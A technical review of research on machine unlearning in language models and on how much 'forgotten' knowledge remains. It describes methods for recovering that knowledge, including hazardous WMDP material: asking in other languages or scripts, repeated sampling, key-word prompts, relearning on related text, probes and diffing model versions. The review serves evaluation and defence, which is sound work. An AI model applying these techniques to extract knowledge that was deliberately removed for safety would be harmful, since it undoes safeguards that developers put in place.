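Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, then made it forget 1 per cent of the authors in the same or another language, using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred reply. They then asked about those authors in all five languages. A separate model scored how closely each answer matched the meaning of the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

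After learning the facts in English, the model scored 93 on English questions. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points. Unlearning in German lowered it by only 17, and unlearning in Chinese by only 7, so a provider that carried out an erasure request in Chinese would have left most of the English answers in place. Unlearning in English lowered the score by 55 points for facts learned in Turkish and 41 for facts learned in German, but had no effect on facts learned in Chinese.

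Their results are weaker evidence about whether someone can get around English unlearning by switching languages. The model that learned the facts in English scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages before any unlearning, so there was little for unlearning to remove in those languages. Results may differ for facts that a model has probably read in many languages, such as a famous person's birthplace.

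Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script. They measure what remains as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. $U$ is the unlearned model, $FT$ the model before unlearning, and $O$ a model trained without the forgotten facts. An $R$ of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the facts, and an $R$ of 1 means that it has forgotten nothing. This corrects for guessing, which most of the other tests here do not.

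By this measure, RMU removed everything in the language used for unlearning. It removed 91 per cent when only the language of the question changed, and 63.5 per cent on average when the language of the answer changed too. In the worst language, it removed only 25 per cent. These percentages exaggerate how much remained, because training on the facts had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average in the original language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language.

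A change of script can matter as much as a change of language. In one example, Skow and colleagues used questions in romanised Hindi (written in Latin letters) to make a model forget which genre an invented author writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi's own script. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly reports that, after unlearning in English, a model passed TOFU's test of forgetting in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed it in Hindi's own script.

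Forgetting often carries over in part to other languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning in several languages at once made forgetting stronger and more even in the languages left out. But using every language takes a lot of resources, and Skow and colleagues found that it did more damage to facts the model should keep. Results also depend on the scoring method. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), many facts almost disappeared under exact-match scoring, but a measure of similarity in meaning still detected clear traces of them.

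### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still state that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a test of forgetting should also cover such related facts.

They represent a model's knowledge as a graph. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France), with a score for how confident the model is in it. The facts to be forgotten come from YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million such triples, many drawn from Wikipedia. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they picked 200 facts that the model was confident in and made it forget them.

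To find out what remained around a target, they started from its subject and took candidate facts from the database. They asked the unlearned model whether each was true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options, and computed the entropy of its answer:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it splits that probability evenly between two. A fact entered the graph if the model answered "yes" with an entropy of at most 1, which requires a probability of at least one half. The search then continued from the objects of the accepted facts, along paths of up to three steps.

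Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read the resulting graph and rated from 0 to 5 how surely it could infer the target from those facts alone. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating:

$$\text{UES} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}\right]$$

A target that drops from 5 to 4 contributes 0.2. Wei and colleagues also computed the score when the judge saw only the target fact and the model's confidence in it, which is close to an ordinary test. The table shows some of the results for Llama. LoRA is a form of training that uses less compute. It adds small matrices to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

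| Method and training text | Score, target alone | Score, with related facts | Nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 99% |
| NPO with LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 94% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights, questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26% |

In most settings the score fell by at least 20 per cent once the judge had access to the related facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30 per cent. Some of the largest percentage falls mean little because the method had hardly worked to begin with. The score for training on random labels, for example, fell by 74 per cent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. Methods whose scores fell little had often destroyed much of the surrounding knowledge, as gradient ascent did here, although NPO trained on questions mostly avoided this.

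The judge seems reliable enough. Three PhD students rated 50 of the graphs, with some facts hidden at random, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. When the ratings differed, the judge had sometimes found a path through a large graph that the students missed.

It is less clear what counts as inferring a fact. In one case, the model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it was still confident that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the first fact from the other two, but they only make it plausible, since a company can own buildings by many architects. The unlearned model did not do this reasoning itself, and the judge had a specific fact to look for, which a user might not have.

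A model retrained without the target but with its neighbours would presumably hold the same related facts, so the judge could infer the target from that model too. An unlearned model that allows this inference can therefore still meet the standard of retraining. Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires that a capable adversary can't work out the fact by questioning the model. But an agent with a search tool could fetch the related facts from outside, so deleting them from the weights would do a lot of damage and give little protection.

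In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions with six logical structures, which the unlearned model had to reason through itself. For example, to name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, the model must know that he was French, but the question does not mention France. They measured how far accuracy fell relative to the original model. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell by 72 per cent on direct questions but by only 27 per cent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. With RMU on the same model, accuracy fell less on direct questions (22 per cent) than on questions that combine several conditions (88 per cent).

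Success and failure are both hard to interpret. A model can fail a multi-step question because unlearning damaged its reasoning or a different fact that the question requires. It can also guess correctly, because there are few continents and the name Louis Joseph already suggests Europe. Even an answer that does depend on the forgotten fact may not reveal it, since "Europe" does not identify the country.

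### Repeated sampling

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what this does to forgetting. They define

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right]$$

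where each $S$ scores how much one of $k$ sampled answers reveals. If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ samples reveals the fact. For a question that leaks with probability $p$ on each independent try,

$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each sample has a probability $p = 0.02$ of leaking the fact, the chance of at least one leak in 50 samples is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent.

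In practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n = 200$ answers per question. If $c$ of them leak, they estimate leak@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain a leak. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, with 10 per cent of the authors to forget and no restriction on which tokens the model could sample. An automatic check decided whether each answer implied the correct one. RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples the model's answers, adds those that leak to the forget set and trains again.

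| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Under NPO, some questions evidently leak often and others hardly ever. If every question leaked 20.6 per cent of the time, eight samples would produce at least one leak for 84 per cent of questions, but the measured figure is 48 per cent. One therefore can't calculate the eight-sample figure from the average leak rate alone.

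The retrained model never saw the facts, yet after 128 samples it had given the correct answer to 62 per cent of the questions. It must have guessed, which isn't hard when a question is about an author's genre. Another question, from the news version of MUSE, is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article also produced the right answer, 669, within 64 tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat the rising scores as evidence that unlearned models still hold the information, but a model without it would reach most of NPO's score of 0.745.

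The formula for $R$ from Skow and colleagues can separate the two. For this table, it gives 0.31 for NPO with one sample and 0.47 with 128. So NPO left some knowledge in the model, and repeated sampling exposed more of it, though much less than the raw scores suggest. RULE scores far below the retrained model, which means it avoids correct answers that a model that had never seen the fact would sometimes guess, though this is good for withholding the fact.

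Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues let the model choose only from its few most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU barely changed as they drew more answers. A provider can therefore reduce this kind of leak without further unlearning, at least while it controls how the model runs.

### Key words in the question

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to find out what unlearning changes in the way a model reads a question. They removed one token at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became:

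$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

Here $LP$ is the average log probability of the answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $x_i$ is the removed token. The tokens with the largest positive values are the key words. The researchers applied this to three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and six unlearning methods, including RMU and versions of gradient ascent and NPO.

On questions about news articles, the key words stayed largely the same in 70 per cent of cases where the unlearned models still answered correctly, but in only 35 per cent of cases they now got wrong. The gap was smaller on questions about the Harry Potter books (50 per cent against 28) and smallest on WMDP (24 against 18). Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. The comparison is not enough to show this, because the key words are those that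 support whatever answer the model gave, so a different answer would tend to have different key words whatever caused the change.

Their recovery experiment is better evidence. They added to the question a short phrase that drew attention to some of the original key words, and used greedy decoding. This restored 51 per cent of the lost answers on news, 31 per cent on the books and 54 per cent on WMDP. Random sampling without the phrase restored 34, 15 and 31 per cent. The researchers say their method restored about twice as many answers. That is right for the books, but the ratio is nearer 1.5 for news and 1.7 for WMDP.

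The added phrase contains only words from the question and a question word such as "how", so it does not supply the answer. But the researchers tried different subsets of each question's key words, which gave the model several chances, and they needed the original model to identify those words. On multiple-choice questions like WMDP's, several chances can produce a correct answer by luck, and the comparison did not include a model that had never known the answers. The results on news and the books are therefore more convincing. They also suggest that an agent might recall more than a chatbot because it repeats a question's key words whenever it writes a search phrase, so the agent format may change recall even without tools.

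Training for longer did not solve the problem. When Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained a model with NPO and a KL term, they could at first recover many of the forgotten answers, but with further training the model produced irrelevant or meaningless text. RMU damaged the model's output less, but training with it for longer hardly reduced the share of answers they could recover.

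## Tests that retrain or inspect the weights for leftover knowledge

A model that fails every reworded question may still hold the fact. Researchers with access to the weights can check for it by training the model a little more to see whether the fact comes back, or by reading the model's activations while it processes a question.

The simplest relearning test trains the unlearned model on the forget set again. On its own this shows little, because any model can learn facts from text that contains them. The method in *BLADE* (2026) had an almost perfect forgetting score on direct questions about TOFU authors, and the score fell after one more pass over the forget set. The same might happen with a model that had never seen those authors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a more useful comparison, with a model retrained without the forget set. Models unlearned with its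 method relearned TOFU answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal tuning, but still faster than the retrained model, which suggests that some knowledge remained.

A better test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and then asks about the others. If the model can now recall those, and nobody could have inferred them from the training text, they must still have been in the weights.

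### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the final weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. Formally,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

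where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, and split them at random into a set $T$ of 628 and a set $V$ of 157.
2. Make the model forget both sets, using plain sentences.
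3. Train the unlearned model on $T$, now as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on $V$.

The third step teaches the model nothing about $V$, but it can undo a general habit of withholding answers that unlearning instilled for both sets. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

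The experiments tested Llama-3-8B on dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP, all of which it had learned in its original training. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5 per cent, every recovery rate was at least 88 per cent. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. The model recovered the forgotten dates even after RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on other questions dropped to 25 per cent.

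The test works only if $V$ cannot be inferred from $T$. If a question in $T$ and another in $V$ relied on the same fact about a virus, training on $T would teach the model the answer to both, and the result would look like recovery. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP because it contains such overlaps. They also built a set with no overlap by pairing random names with random birth years, and taught it to the model before unlearning. A model that never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent on $V$ after training on $T$, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

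On the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, this is about the rate expected from the model that never learned them, so these two methods may have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. If so, unlearning probably leaves less residual knowledge in experiments on TOFU and MUSE Books, which add the facts this way, than in experiments on famous people.

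A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on $T$ might not expose $V$. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by teaching the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and unlearning some of them only in the second half, so that the facts remained in the first. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82 per cent on the others. Training on $T$ brought the unlearned birthdays back to 83 per cent, so the test detected the remaining knowledge in this artificial example.

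### Loosely related text

Retraining can recover forgotten text even when the new training data comes from outside the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, made it forget the excerpt, and then trained it on general facts about the characters, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model could again reproduce some of the second half word for word, especially when it had been made to forget with gradient ascent or NPO. The facts couldn't have taught the model the novel's exact wording, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

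They had similar success with hazardous knowledge. They trained Zephyr-7B on paragraphs from public articles, which gave no direct answers to the test questions, and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 before unlearning, 1 after NPO and 5.08 after the extra training. These scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 rated the quality of the whole answer and some of the unlearned models wrote gibberish. Training on almost any normal text could raise their scores by making them fluent again. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that relearning after gradient ascent raised Zephyr's accuracy on forgotten questions by 17 percentage points, but the training had largely repaired a broken model, whose general accuracy also rose from 26 to 55 per cent.

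Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to association. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", made it forget them, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" again in every test when the lists had repeated the pair seven times, but in none when the pair had appeared only once.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name. They then retrained some models on other questions about the same authors, and some on full-name questions about different authors. The second group recovered more names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered no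 names, even though the retraining text contained them.

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrase "The full name of the author is", which every answer shares, and affects the name itself less. Training on the same phrase for other authors restores it, and the model then produces the name. When they paraphrased the forget set into varied sentences before unlearning, the names no longer came back after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 instead of 0.10 on the retain set.

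This complicates the advice to choose a loosely related topic, but it's still unclear which text is enough. Yoon and colleagues found one case where even *Lorem ipsum* filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies methods in the RMU family, reports that a few related examples fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated ones did not.

### Methods built to resist relearning

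Since Deeb and Roger published their test, researchers have used it to design better methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at which parts of a model's activations unlearning changes. Activations vary a lot in a few dominant directions, which many inputs share, and only a little in the rest. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derive

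$$\text{share recovered in direction } k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $n$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has undone 90 per cent of the change in one direction, it has undone only about 2 per cent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions when computing the unlearning loss. It works best with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the training gradients in a similar way, and with MLP breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. The table gives accuracy on $V$ for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training on $T$.

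| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Guessing gives about 25 per cent accuracy. Counting only accuracy above that level, training on $T$ brought RMU back to 91 per cent of the original on cybersecurity, but brought the full combination back to only 20 per cent. On biology, the combination regained only 4 per cent. General accuracy barely fell. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU without CIR helped RMU and MLP breaking only modestly.

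So the 2024 finding that unlearning hides most pretrained facts rather than removing them no longer holds for every method. But a method can resist the attack its developers tried and fail against another. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which was designed to make retraining difficult, and recovered the information by trying many more training settings. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another defence, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model so that forgetting survives the most damaging small change to the weights. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently.

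Ordinary training can also bring facts back by accident. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that unlearned models regained some forgotten knowledge after training on general instructions that did not contain it. The paper's method, update-matched unlearning, reduced both this accidental recovery and recovery from deliberate retraining. A developer who trains an unlearned model to use tools as an agent might therefore restore some facts without meaning to.

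### Reading the activations

A probe looks for leftover knowledge without retraining the model. The researcher records the activations $h$ at one layer for many inputs and trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard form,

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can find only information that lies along a fixed direction. For example, it might learn which direction separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

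Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a stronger probe that writes whole answers. To build it, they trained a new output layer on some of the forgotten questions, then tested it on the rest. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO the model answered 2004, but a probe a few layers earlier gave the correct year, 2005. Their paper has the same main title as the one by Wei and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*

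They also prove that this can happen in principle. A model's output depends only on the differences between token scores, so a change in the activations that raises every score equally leaves the output the same. A fact could therefore be fully present in the activations without affecting any answer. Their unlearning method trains against such probes. On news articles, relearning brought back 61 per cent less verbatim text after this method than after sharpness-aware minimisation, but only 19 per cent less knowledge of the content.

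A probe's score needs a baseline, because the probe itself learns during training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) measured one for image classifiers. A probe identified the forgotten class 98 per cent of the time in the original model and 45 per cent in a model retrained without that class. In models treated with four unlearning methods, it scored between 70 and 83 per cent. Relative to the 45 per cent baseline, these models had kept about half to three quarters of the information.

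Even a probe score well above the baseline doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. The information may be left over from an earlier step of the computation, and later layers may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to tell texts that a model had memorised, such as a software licence, from close paraphrases. In a small test model, the probe still worked perfectly on texts it had not seen after five kinds of unlearning. They then deleted the direction that the probe reads in Pythia-70M. The probe's advantage at that layer over a comparison with unmemorised texts fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model could still recite the texts, with each token at most about 11 per cent less likely on average, so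 it evidently did not need that direction to remember them. The probe detects only that a text was memorised, not what it says, and a randomly initialised model produced more than half of the average effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that deleting features that only the probe relied on changed a model's output much less than deleting features that the probe and the model shared.

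Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes detect little in models unlearned with RMU, although cleverly worded prompts still extract the information. Relearning is better evidence on whether a model can look up a fact it was made to forget, because it shows that the model can state the information again.

### Comparing the model before and after removal

Removed text can leak even when the new weights contain none of it. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, trained one model with the text to be removed and another from the same starting point without it. They then reconstructed the text from the difference between the two. If $p$ is a token's probability in the older model and $p'$ its probability in the newer one, they score the token by

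$$\log q = \log p' + w\,(\log p - \log p')$$

with $w$ above 1, which exaggerates whatever the removal changed. Take $w = 2$. A token that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 scores $0.3^2/0.1 = 0.9$, while one that stays at 0.4 scores 0.4. The older model alone would have picked the second token, and the comparison picks the first.

The attacker knows the first half of each passage and tries to complete it exactly. On MUSE with Phi-1.5, the attacker completed 0.4 per cent of passages using the newer model alone, 10.1 per cent using the older model alone and 22.4 per cent by comparing the two. With Llama-2-7B, which had memorised more, the older model alone gave 38.4 per cent, and comparing the two raised this only to 43.8 per cent.

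The version published at NeurIPS 2025, retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, limits the claim to deployments that expose the token scores of both the older and newer models. This is realistic for open weights because anyone can keep an old copy. But the weakness comes from having access to both models, so an agent built only on the newer one can't exploit it.

### What leftover knowledge might do for an agent

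None of these relearning or probing experiments gave a model search tools, so they didn't test how leftover knowledge affects search. One hypothesis is that it helps an agent write better queries. An agent that can't say who wrote *The Lurking Fear* might still include "Lovecraft" in a query, which would raise $f$, the chance that the search finds the answer.

Leftover knowledge could also help the agent recognise the right result among several, and so raise $u$. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) offers indirect support. The researchers taught a model facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. When a fact had been taught by repeating a statement, the statement kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained. Such a model might still favour the true statement when it reads it. But this model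 forgot as a side effect of learning later facts, whereas gradient ascent and NPO deliberately lower the probability that survived here.

Finally, the agent could answer from memory after a failed search, as one apparently did when it gave Stephen King's birthplace from "general knowledge".

An agent may not need leftover knowledge to recover a fact. In *Digital Metabolism* (2026), a model's recall of the chosen facts fell from 100 per cent to zero and a linear probe's accuracy at one layer fell to chance, but the model answered every question correctly when given the text. The facts may have survived in other layers, but the model evidently did not need to be able to recall them to read them from the text.

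The control that would settle the matter is a model never trained on the fact, given the same tools and the same collection of documents. If leftover knowledge only adds direct recall, the chain from question to answer predicts how far the unlearned model should be ahead:

$$P_{\text{unlearned}} - P_{\text{never trained}} = r\,(1 - s f u)$$

With the invented values used earlier, the gap is only 0.035. A clearly larger gap would suggest that leftover knowledge also improved the search or the reading. Trajectories could show which of the two it improved. For example, it would point to the search if the unlearned model put the answer into its search phrases before any tool had returned it, and did so more often than the control. A search tool that returns only irrelevant pages would isolate the answers that come from memory.

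TOFU makes this control easy to build. But if Deeb and Roger are right that recently added facts are easier to erase, a small gap on TOFU would be weak evidence about erasing knowledge of Stephen King, which the model learned during its original training.

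## Experiments that put the forgotten fact in the prompt

Researchers can give a model, in its prompt, a text that contains the answer. This tests whether the model uses the text, separately from whether it would have searched for the text and found it. The score then depends only on how much the model still recalls ($r$) and how well it uses the text ($u$).

### Six unlearning methods with the answer in view

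Peng and colleagues trained two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, on TOFU's facts about invented authors and then made them forget 5 per cent of the authors (ten people and 200 questions). They asked every question twice. The first prompt contained only the question. The second also contained TOFU's reference answer and an instruction to answer from it, so the model could pass by copying.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each answer right or wrong, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97.5 per cent of the 120 answers the annotator also marked. Grading this way avoids the main weakness of ROUGE-L, which can give a high score to a wrong answer that is worded like the right one. Peng and colleagues also trained for up to 20 passes over the forget set instead of TOFU's usual five, because a method can look harmless if training stops before it has finished unlearning.

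On Gemma, the six methods cut the score with the text in the prompt by 15.5 to 100 per cent. RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference brought it close to zero. The table gives the share of correct answers for most of the methods. The last column is this reference's own calculation, which uses the earlier correction $u = (P - r)/(1 - r)$ to remove answers from memory.

| Model and method | Without the text | With the text | Use of the text (u) |
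|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that UNDIAL preserves use of the text best, which is true for Qwen but not for Gemma. On Gemma, UNDIAL and NPO score about the same with the text, but the UNDIAL model recalled twice as many answers without it, so its use of the text is slightly lower than NPO's. UNDIAL also forgot too little, since its score without the text stayed above that of a model retrained without the ten authors.

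RMU looks like the best of the six methods on Gemma by the usual measures, because it left no direct recall of the forgotten authors and kept the most knowledge of everything else. The problem appears only in the test that puts the text in the prompt.

One question is how the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French-focused writings. According to the supplied text, he uses elements of Middle Eastern culture and his experiences of growing up in Kuwait City. Gemma repeated this correctly before unlearning. After RMU, it wrote "denden'den'dendenden" and continued that way. Gradient ascent produced a string of the letter "n", and DPO produced the single word "patrie". The NPO model started with words from the text and then wrote about the author's "Gulf-Fieber". Of the unlearned models, only the UNDIAL one answered correctly.

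A model that writes gibberish may have failed to read the text, or it may be unable to write about the topic at all. The second explains at least part of the result for RMU on Gemma. Without the text, the RMU model's ROUGE-L score was 0.04, while models that Maini and colleagues tested before training them on facts about the authors scored around 0.4, mostly because their sentences had the right form. The RMU model evidently wrote few normal sentences about these authors, whether or not it had the answer.

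Results on a second dataset, PISTOL, suggest that unlearning also harms a model's ability to read facts from its prompt. PISTOL consists of invented sales contracts between companies, and Peng and colleagues made Gemma forget all the contracts between two of them. With the answers in its prompt, the RMU model scored 0.78 in ROUGE-L, so its sentences were much like the reference answers, but only 25 per cent of its answers were correct. The test seems to have had only about 20 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 0.05.

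### Why forgetting might spread to reading

Peng and colleagues blame the forget term in the loss, which penalises the model for its behaviour on the forget set. They argue that the effect isn't limited to answers from memory. Gradient difference also changes the model's internal representation of the answer's words, so the model handles them badly when they appear in a supplied text. NPO makes the answer less likely after the question, and this may carry over to prompts that contain the answer. RMU scrambles the activations for anything that resembles the forget set, including a passage about a forgotten author. UNDIAL does less harm, they think, because it has a fixed target.

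This account fits RMU best, because RMU's loss directly targets the disturbance. It is less convincing for NPO, whose loss covers only questions without a text. Nothing in that loss requires the lower probability to carry over to questions with a text, and it mostly didn't carry over, since $u$ stayed near 0.8. Peng and colleagues did not check their explanation by examining the activations, and they leave further theoretical analysis to future work.

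The DPO results partly fit the earlier expectation that a method trained on refusals would interfere with reading less than RMU. Without the text, the DPO model's sample reply was "I'm not able to answer that." With the text, it used about half of the answers it did not recall, far more than the RMU model but fewer than the NPO model. Training only on questions therefore doesn't fully preserve a model's ability to use answers in the prompt.

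A simpler explanation is that stronger unlearning does more damage of every kind. On Gemma, the methods that eliminated recall also left the model unable to use the text. At the other extreme, the model trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, still recalled 37.5 per cent of the answers and got 94 per cent right when given the text. If this pattern were unavoidable, a developer would have to choose between making a model forget a fact and preserving its ability to use that fact when it appears in the prompt.

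### Adding a term that protects reading

Peng and colleagues show that the choice is avoidable by adding one more term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_c\, \mathbb{E}_F\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\right)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the full loss of an existing method, $q$ is a question from the forget set, $c$ is a text that answers it, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of the new term. The forget term still acts on the question alone, while the new term acts on the question together with the text and keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's predictions for the same prompt. KL minimisation protects the retain set in the same way. The new term needs no extra correct answers, and a developer can compute the original model's predictions once, before unlearning starts.

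Adding the new term to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL raised the average score with the text from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU accounts for three quarters of the gain on Gemma and almost nine tenths on Qwen. On Gemma, the RMU model with the new term answered 99 per cent of questions correctly when it had the text and 1 per cent when it didn't. So a model can be almost unable to recall a fact directly and still read it from the prompt.

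For NPO, the repair undid some of the forgetting. The score without the text rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. Peng and colleagues call such changes marginal, but their procedure partly guaranteed small changes, because they tried six values of $\lambda_c$ and chose among those that kept the score without the text within 0.06 of the original method's. In their favour, the results on Gemma barely changed across a wide range of values.

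The near-perfect scores with the text are also less impressive than they look, because the new term trains the model on the same pairs of forgotten questions and texts that the main test uses. Tests with other texts are a fairer measure of whether the model has kept a general ability to read about the topic.

### Long and contradictory texts

A search result is rarely a single sentence containing the answer, so Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini expand each answer into a paragraph with extra and sometimes invented details. In another test, they put the true answer in the prompt along with one or more false ones. The table shows the share of correct answers on Gemma, first without the new term and then with it.

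| Method | Answer only | Long paragraph | One false answer added | Five false answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.35 |
| UNDIAL | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.82 |

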